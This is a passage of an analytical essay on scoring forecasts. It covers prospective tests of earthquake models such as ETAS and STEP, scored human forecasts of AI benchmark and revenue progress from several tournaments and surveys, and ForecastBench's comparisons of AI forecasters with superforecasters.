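All 21 models passed CSEP's usual magnitude test, and 20 passed an additional one. This is weak evidence of skill, because nearly all such models assume the same Gutenberg–Richter law. Bayona and colleagues had left the magnitude test out of their study of hybrids for that reason. The Java version of STEP failed the additional test because it forecast relatively more earthquakes between magnitudes 6 and 7 than the law implies, and none above 6 occurred in its region.

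Bayona and colleagues compared the models' skill by measuring each model's information gain over HKJ, the map that had won RELM. The set of models changed over the years, so they divided the test into six periods. They reported the gain per active cell, meaning a cell with at least one earthquake. The last column of the table divides the same total gain by the number of earthquakes.

| Period | Earthquakes | Best model | Gain per active cell | Gain per earthquake |
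|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007–Jan 2009 | 69 | STEP | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Jan 2009–Sep 2010 | 214 | STEP and an early ETAS | 5.85 | 2.43 |
| Sep 2010–Jul 2012 | 72 | STEP, Java version | 2.12 | 1.44 |
| Jul–Oct 2012 | 27 | STEP | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Jan 2013–Jul 2016 | 131 | A combination of ETAS and a smoothing model | 4.16 | 2.57 |
| Oct 2016–Aug 2018 | 38 | ETAS with a changing background rate | 1.91 | 1.66 |

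A gain of 2.57 means the model typically gave about 13 times HKJ's rate to the places where earthquakes struck. Gains were largest in the periods with major aftershock sequences and smallest during the Brawley swarm, when even the best model's lead was not statistically significant.

These gains reflect how well the models forecast the location and magnitude of earthquakes more than their number, because the evaluators first rescaled each forecast to match the number of active bins. They are also gains over HKJ, which is easy to beat after a large shock. Its rates never change, so any model that forecasts more earthquakes near recent ones should do better. The crude rule that Luen and Stark used against M8 also relies on this clustering. A reference model that already includes clustering would be a harder test of how much ETAS adds. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer suggest using ETAS itself as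 the reference, although they note that there are now many versions and no agreement on which to use.

### Are the models getting better?

From 2013 onwards, newer models generally scored higher than older ones. Bayona and colleagues take this as compelling evidence of progress. Comparing periods is harder than it looks, because the models were tested on different earthquakes. The original STEP, which had led in the early years, had stopped running before most of the newer models arrived. The monitoring network had also improved, which may have given newer models better data.

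Comparing models that differ in only one feature avoids most of these problems, because it comes close to a controlled experiment. Two versions of ETAS by the same group differed only in how widely they smoothed earthquakes in space, and the version with finer smoothing did significantly better over the same three and a half years. Another ETAS model, calibrated on earthquakes down to magnitude 2, gained 0.30 over an otherwise identical model calibrated down to magnitude 3.

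Combining models gave mixed results. Averages of ETAS and a smoothing model were among the best entries after 2013, though they did not always beat their components significantly. Other combinations, which weighted each model by its past performance, did not beat the models they contained. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer dislike such averages because they hide bad models. The results only partly support this objection, because some combinations did well.

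CSEP had fixed the forecasts and target earthquakes in advance, but not all of the scoring. Bayona and colleagues introduced the binary score behind these gains in 2022, more than three years after the last daily forecast. The score depends only on whether each cell had any earthquakes, so that one cluster can't dominate the result.

There was good reason to switch from Poisson to binary scores. In December 2016, three earthquakes of about magnitude 5.5 struck a single cell near Hawthorne, Nevada. If a forecast expects 0.002 earthquakes in a cell and three occur, its Poisson score is 3 ln 0.002 − ln 6, or about −20. Its binary score, which depends only on whether any earthquake occurred, is ln 0.002, or about −6. HKJ received almost exactly these scores for the Hawthorne cell in the test of hybrids.

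Maximilian Werner, one of the evaluators, had helped to build several of the best-scoring models. This matters less than it did for M8, because he could not adjust the models while they were running, and anyone can now rescore the published forecasts. But a strict prospective test would have fixed the scoring rule before the first forecast.

The published forecasts already serve as a benchmark for newer models. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) tested a model that adds ETAS to UCERF3, the successor of UCERF2. The model simulated 100,000 possible earthquake catalogues for each day. It improved on the older models in most periods, but during swarms it had no advantage over models that make fewer assumptions about how clusters behave. It also forecast the number of earthquakes well during the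 El Mayor–Cucapah sequence, though only pseudo-prospectively.

### Neural networks against ETAS

Neural networks have had only limited success against ETAS. In *EarthquakeNPP*, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) tested five networks that forecast when and where earthquakes occur. The developers of all five had reported good results on earthquakes, but an earlier benchmark for such networks had serious flaws. Its Japanese data left out November 2010 to December 2011, which includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest recorded in Japan. It also alternated training and test periods, so a network could be trained on the aftershocks of an earthquake it was supposed to forecast.

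Stockman and colleagues instead trained the networks on earlier Californian earthquakes and tested them on later ones. None of the five networks beat ETAS overall. They often forecast timing nearly as well as ETAS, and sometimes slightly better, but ETAS forecast location better in every dataset. Two of the networks could simulate daily earthquake catalogues for CSEP's tests. On the dataset covering all of California, ETAS passed the count test on 85% of days, compared with 72% and 70% for the two networks.

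The networks did best in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate, and worst after large shocks. One likely reason is that, unlike ETAS, they did not receive the magnitudes of past earthquakes. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well a network given the same information as ETAS could do. Two earlier networks that forecast only the timing of earthquakes had moderately beaten a version of ETAS that also forecast only timing.

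All of these comparisons used past earthquakes, and none of the 21 next-day models was a neural network. Bayona and colleagues recommend testing neural networks prospectively. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer expect researchers to produce a great many forecasts by feeding whatever data they can find into AI systems, and think that CSEP's rules may be the only protection against false claims of success.

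### Too few large earthquakes

That protection requires tests that can tell good forecasts from bad ones. California had only four main shocks of magnitude 6 or more between 2006 and 2015. At that rate, it would take a century to collect the 40 or so needed to show that one forecast is better than another that predicts twice as many earthquakes.

Testing the whole world collects data on large earthquakes much faster, and Schoenberg and Schorlemmer recommend it. But on CSEP's original global grid, the spatial test could not reliably reject even forecasts with no useful information. Larger cells make a test more powerful but less informative about where earthquakes will strike. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer admit that nobody knows the best compromise, or how far to trust the current results.

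The shortage is less serious if large earthquakes follow the same rules as small ones, because tests on thousands of small earthquakes then also test how well a model forecasts large ones. If large earthquakes follow different rules, learning to forecast them meaningfully may take centuries. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer lean towards the view that the rules are the same, and point out that defenders of the characteristic earthquake hypothesis also used to defend it by citing a lack of data.

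HKJ's record supports them up to a point, since a map of magnitude 2 earthquakes was the best guide to earthquakes of magnitude 5. But the official models scored better at El Mayor–Cucapah and Kaikōura, which is a reason for doubt at magnitude 7. In simulations by Helmstetter and Sornette, where the earthquakes obeyed ETAS exactly, the model could forecast only about 20% of the largest. So most large earthquakes may be unforeseeable even if they follow the same rules as small ones. Forecasts of AI disasters face a similar problem when the only test data are minor incidents.

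### What the tests are worth

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer complain that a test result rarely shows which part of a model to change. A forecast combines a background rate, a rule for aftershocks and a method of smoothing, and a poor score could come from any of them. Strader and colleagues made the same complaint about the RELM tests. They mapped the score differences to find where one forecast beat another, but such maps have no significance test.

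The next-day evaluation partly answers this criticism. The two ETAS versions differed only in smoothing, so comparing them showed which setting to change. STEP's problems after the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake made one plausible explanation for the low counts less likely. A testing centre can learn more in this way if it asks for families of models that differ in one feature. Most of the evaluation's other recommendations, such as allowing the number of aftershocks to vary by region, are still hypotheses that need their own prospective tests.

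The tests have had little influence on official hazard models. The third version of California's official model uses HKJ for one branch of its background earthquakes, but it still bases its forecasts of large earthquakes on known faults. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer say it can be unclear whether anyone uses CSEP's results in practice. The agencies that issue public forecasts in Italy and New Zealand use models of the ETAS and STEP types, so the results are relevant to their work. But this doesn't show that the tests led them to choose those models.

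The public forecasts have a mixed record. In Italy, they agreed well with the earthquakes of the past decade except during the sequences of 2012 and of 2016 to 2017. In the second sequence, the models initially forecast too few earthquakes, and the forecasters soon applied a correction. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) found in *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* that several of the Italian models were substantially miscalibrated. In New Zealand, ETAS matched the number of earthquakes in the six months after the Darfield earthquake of 2010, but significantly overestimated the number in the three months after the Kaikōura earthquake.

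Bayona and colleagues nevertheless call the next-day results a milestone and strong support for using such models in public forecasts. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer would agree that ETAS has proved itself prospectively, which they find extremely impressive. But they ask whether its detailed maps change any safety decisions, or let officials declare an area safe sooner, compared with a much simpler aftershock formula from 1989. The next-day test can't answer this, because nobody compared the decisions that ETAS and the formula would have led to.

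The results justify using these models to forecast aftershocks in the days and weeks after a large earthquake, with extra caution in the first two days. They do not support using the models to predict when the next large earthquake will occur.

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer still conclude, without qualification, that CSEP is worthwhile. They contrast it with wildfire forecasting, where many proposed models are not defined well enough to score, and with epidemiology, where forecasters commonly use models at least 50 years old and pay little attention to how well they fit. They also argue that seismology is unlikely to make substantial progress without this kind of testing. Without the evidence gathered after 2010, for example, the Californian hybrids would still look like the best long-term earthquake forecasts for the state.

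## Human forecasts of AI progress that have been scored

AI forecasting has no counterpart to CSEP, but since 2021 several groups have collected dated forecasts about AI and compared them with what happened. Some forecasters were paid generalists and some were AI specialists. A few graded their own predictions.

### A contest on two exams

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the system.

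Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the outcome was 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the crowd's probability distribution. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on video recognition, but slower than forecast on resistance to altered images.

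The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' main mistake was leaving almost no room for a jump. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that LAMBADA, an older benchmark, had seen scores rise from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

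This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the distributions could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose software had no such limit. That forecast was for 2026, four years later, yet it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that they turned out well. The outcome was at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal first, followed in order by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), its superforecasters, and Hypermind.

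This ranking is weak evidence because it depends on only two outcomes and one of the entrants drew it up. The XPT's participants had made forecasts for 2024 and 2030 but not for 2023, so Steinhardt judged them by the probability Metaculus gave to the 2024 scores exceeding the participants' 95th percentiles. A group that disagreed with Metaculus therefore did badly before the 2024 scores were known.

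Steinhardt's check on his own reasoning is more useful. He had published a list of the improvements he expected, so he could see which of them had raised the scores. He had named most of those that did, but had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data, and had overlooked that the next record-holder on MATH might be trained on less mathematics than the last one. CSEP's scores rarely show which part of a model to change, but forecasters can find out if they write down the parts of their forecast beforehand.

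One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT said they had withdrawn from the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A less scrupulous participant could have used that knowledge to win.

### The XPT against two simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

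By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension. The last row refers to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

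| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On these four questions, the experts typically gave the actual outcome 2.8 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, a lead of about 1.04 per question in log score. That would be a large lead over many independent questions, but all four outcomes depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

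The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts also forecast almost twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were more than thirty times too high. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. They may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

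Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did worse than two reference models, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change is very hard to beat on such questions, but it would have been very inaccurate on MATH. People might have outscored the no-change model in a tournament with more questions about AI benchmarks.

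Taking the median of all the forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", but none that they beat the trend. Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. For the average *p̄* of *n* forecasts *pᵢ* and an outcome *x*, which is 0 or 1,

(*p̄* − *x*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *x*)² − (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

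The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If one person says 10%, another says 50% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. The average forecast, 30%, has a squared error of 0.49. Medians don't follow this equation exactly, but they reduce error in a similar way. Neither method can remove an error that everyone shares. For example, any average of the two groups' forecasts for the olympiad would have been below 9%.

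The institute found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views on existential risk. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### A standing panel of experts

The XPT took place once, so it could not track how forecasters responded to new evidence. In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people five or six questions a month and is meant to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first 339 experts, who were computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. They answered alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and accurate forecasters can win prizes.

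LEAP's scoring is proper. It uses the Brier score for probabilities. For quantities, panellists usually give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. If a forecaster gives *v* as the value with a chance α of exceeding the outcome *y*, the penalty is

α(*y* − *v*) if *y* ≥ *v*, and (1 − α)(*v* − *y*) otherwise.

At α = 0.25, the penalty per unit of error is three times as large for guessing too high as for guessing too low. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting a value they think has a 75% chance of being exceeded.

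The panel is not a random sample. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found that the main results hardly changed. But the company employees who didn't respond may have known the most, and reweighting can't show what they would have said.

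Few of LEAP's questions have reached their deadlines, but some early outcomes are known. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

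A reader pointed out that this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and the top four had solved three between them. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, a score of five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecasts were too low under the question's rules, which depend on the reported score, but it is much less clear how far the experts misjudged the models' ability.

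Their forecast of METR's time horizon was more clearly wrong. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for the preview of Mythos. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by just another 10% in the more than seven months left in the year. Kinniment and colleagues still saw rapid improvement in November, so the final figure should be well above 3.4 hours if METR can measure it.

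The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. This is close to the trend from 2019 to 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, describes that trend in Planned Obsolescence (2026) as a little less than two doublings a year. So the experts seem to have followed the trend, roughly as the XPT's results suggested they should, just as progress was speeding up.

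### A Millennium Prize Problem, fourteen years early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous mathematics problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts gave in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another of these problems by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

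It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AI agents had found the solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day.

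Counting the event as having happened gives the 60% forecast a squared error of 0.16 and the 20% forecast 0.64. Neither forecast is absurd, but the timing was surprising. A 20% chance spread evenly over the years to 2030 leaves only about 4% for the first year, and less if the experts expected AI to keep improving. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a chance of 50% or more by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

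LEAP's question requires credible reports of a solution from the Clay Mathematics Institute, not just proofs. If people did part of the work, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require two years between publication and any prize, but LEAP's question does not require a prize.

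Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was stricter than LEAP's question because it required that an AI "operating independently" solve a problem and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the solution. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof could resolve LEAP's question without resolving this one.

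One LEAP result is also a reason for caution about choosing AI forecasters by their record on other subjects. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some members of the public. On the Millennium question, people with better scores tended to expect slower progress, so their forecasts were further from what happened, though the correlation was weak.

### An annual survey of AI enthusiasts

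LEAP's organisers sought out prominent experts, while the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited most of the 421 people in its survey for 2025 through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior and expecting very rapid progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025. A second starting value, where given, is one that OpenAI announced for its o3 model while the survey was open.

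| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
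| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts look good, though the FrontierMath median, which looks almost perfect, combines two groups that were both wrong. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. A testing centre would have given everyone the same starting data and the same deadline.

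Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%, but on revenue only 58% did. These percentages can mislead about calibration because up to 149 people were forecasting the same outcome. If FrontierMath had ended the year at 60%, a large share of the ranges would have missed together.

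Participants underestimated revenue for several reasons. The starting figure was too low because it included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The combined total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants also expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in four areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average squared error of these medians is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The fourth forecast, on persuasion, was never scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

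Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters predicted benchmark scores well but had mixed results on AI's effects in the world. One reason may be that forecasters can extrapolate from a long series of benchmark scores, while data on real effects are scarce. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, invited entries for a new edition with questions about how much AI speeds up work, as well as about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion.

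### Forecasters who grade themselves

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate that progress on its quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

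That figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew more or less as predicted. To keep these seven from dominating, they averaged within categories first and then across them, which gives 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason is sensible, since computing power is less uncertain than what AI can do with it. But they chose the weights after the outcomes were known, and that choice affects the figure more than most of the individual results do.

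The grade for METR's time horizon varies just as much with the forecast used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they published with the scenario, which contained an error. By the rule that RELM's organisers applied to Ebel and colleagues' faulty forecasts, the published graph should be the one graded for 2025.

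Lifland and Kokotajlo gave their own scenario a poor mark for its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because they had since concluded that the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than they had believed. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project suggested that this arguably made the grade too harsh, since the speed-up did grow during the year.

The qualitative grades are harder to trust. The authors judged most of those predictions to be on pace, including several about Agent-1, the scenario's fictional AI system of late 2025. One reader objected that the published graph showed Agent-1 completing tasks lasting between a week and a month with 80% success, which no real system came near. The descriptions of Agent-1 were loose enough that a much weaker system could fit them.

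Cotra's forecasts are easier to score because she gives probabilities. She came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, but she reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated scores on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also reports that she expected AI revenue of about $17 billion, when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

She forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours. A month later METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she decided that her forecast was much too low. The estimate was very uncertain, but the model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She then guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's tasks can't measure a horizon that long, so it may never be possible to score either forecast reliably.

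Cotra also listed ten milestones for 2026. She gave each of the five easier ones about an 80% chance and each of the five harder ones about 20%, so she expected AI to reach five of the ten by the end of the year. She reviewed them on 13 August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and concluded that AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

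Her conclusion depends on whether the unclear cases count. AI had clearly passed two milestones, by finishing a Pokémon game and by solving every problem in the 2026 mathematics olympiad. She thought it could probably also make a simple visual novel, though she had no example that met her conditions. She counted a publishable mathematics paper as achieved "in spirit", because AI had proved new results even if it could not write them up well. About 60% of the forecast period had passed, so if the five milestones expected by its end arrive at a steady rate, AI should have passed three. Counting all four cases puts AI a third ahead of schedule, in line with her estimate, while counting only the two clear ones puts it a third behind.

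The wording of the milestones changed slightly between January and August. One milestone in the January list was an AI that could match a top player of the game Slay the Spire 2, but the August version specified a top player with 50 hours of practice. No AI had met either standard, so the change did not affect the count.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell from the 48% success rate how good the forecasting was. That rate would be impressive if the predictions were bold and poor if they were safe.

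### Whether forecasters always underestimate AI

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, on benchmarks and elsewhere. Their forecasts were too low for revenue, help with dangerous weapons and the Millennium problems, but too high for resistance to altered images, software repairs and public concern. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of what its authors measured. Because the errors go in both directions, they don't support a simple rule such as doubling every forecast.

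Some of these forecasts fit a different pattern, in which people underestimate progress before a jump and overestimate it afterward. Forecasts for MATH in 2022 and for FrontierMath before o3 were far too low. After o3, forecasts for FrontierMath and software repairs were too high. The XPT is an exception, because its participants' forecasts were still too low after they had months to revise them following the jump on MATH. The pattern comes from looking back at a handful of cases, so it needs to be tested on new benchmarks before anyone relies on it.

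Scoring only the questions that have closed also exaggerates underestimation. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can close early only if the answer is yes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 100 such events a 50% chance. At a constant rate over 15 years, four or five of the events will happen in the first year, and none of the others can yet count as failures. Someone who scored only the closed questions after that year would wrongly conclude that the panel's forecasts were too low, because every event scored had happened.

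LEAP's Millennium question closes in this way, and a record such as the best time horizon can also pass a forecast early but can never fall back below it. The early results from 2026 should therefore count for less than they seem to, although the timing of the score alone can't easily explain a time horizon that had almost reached the year-end forecast by May. The Steinhardt contest and the AI Digest survey don't have this problem, because every question had a fixed date, and their errors went in both directions. Organisers can avoid the bias by asking for the probability at several dates and scoring every question at each date, including questions where nothing has happened.

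The results also depend on which questions are chosen. Cotra admits that she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. AI companies can train their models on tasks with clear answers, and they compete for high scores on well-known benchmarks. A list of messier tasks, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests, would probably have shown slower progress. The XPT, by contrast, asked about many slow-moving quantities, which made cautious forecasts look better.

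The record also contains less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The AI Digest's participants, *AI 2027* and Cotra all overestimated scores on the same software benchmark in the same year. The forecasters also overlap. Lifland made forecasts for Steinhardt's contest before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Cotra took part in the survey. Many of the scores depended on a few jumps in benchmark results, such as those on MATH in 2022 and FrontierMath in 2024. Hundreds of people have made thousands of forecasts, but probably fewer than 31 outcomes, the number of earthquakes in the RELM test, separate good forecasters of AI from lucky ones.

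## Live tests of AI systems as forecasters

LEAP's experts answer five or six questions a month, but an AI system can answer hundreds in a day. Since 2024, two continuing tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, have therefore collected scored forecasts much faster than any human tournament. AI systems give dated probabilities for events that have not happened yet, and the organisers score every entrant with the same formula once the outcomes are known. These are the existing tests most similar to CSEP. The main difference is that CSEP ran the modellers' code itself, while these organisers mostly let developers run their own.

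### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute starts a new ForecastBench round every two weeks, with 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, taken from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, from templates and regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Outside developers may enter any method based on a language model, under the rules in the institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*.

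According to the slides for *ForecastBench* (2025), the organisers build the question set ten days before the forecasts are due. Developers receive it at the start of the due date and have 24 hours to answer. Each market question comes with the market's price from the day the organisers built the set, so the price is ten days old when developers see it.

A common deadline makes forecasts comparable, but Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has none. It compares three AI systems with experts and the Metaculus crowd. One system made its forecasts on 16 June, while another made some as late as 27 July, with up to six more weeks of news.

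Systems that enter in different months answer different questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out the details from the benchmark's public code. If *p* is the forecast, *m* the market price on the due date and *x* the outcome, the adjusted score on a market question is

(*p* − *x*)² − (*m* − *x*)².

A negative average means the forecaster did better than the market. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the score remains proper. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from how well the models did on them. Entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions, and any missing answer counts as a forecast of 50%, so they can't gain much by skipping the hard ones.

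New systems are added to the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings on market questions are unstable. A preliminary leaderboard ranks them after about ten days, using only dataset questions.

For publication, the Forecasting Research Institute adds the average market error back to the adjusted score and converts the result, *B*, to an index, 100(1 − √*B*). Always answering 50% scores about 50 points. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is an improper score. The institute conceded the error but said it doesn't affect the ranking, because the conversion is applied to the averages and preserves their order.

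### The parity claim

In October 2025, the best model in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A survey published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

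In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading AI system, made by Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Tests comparing overall accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

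A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. In Dominus's figures for market questions, the superforecasters' average adjusted score was −0.0173 and Cassi's was −0.0220, each with a margin of error of about 0.017. Cassi could therefore be better than the superforecasters by as much as 0.029 or worse by as much as 0.020, and the test could have missed either gap. Both gaps are larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

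Most of the uncertainty in comparing AI systems with human forecasters comes from the human score. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI systems have since answered up to 3,076 market questions, none of them the same as the human ones. More answers from AI systems will not make the human score more precise.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, criticised the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It noted that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. The company also questioned the institute's view that market questions test judgement about novel events. One of the institute's examples was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a climate database can largely answer.

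A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October article objected that it favored the human crowd by comparing its median, which has the advantage of averaging, with a single model. This was a fair complaint about GPT-4.5 but is a weaker one about Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

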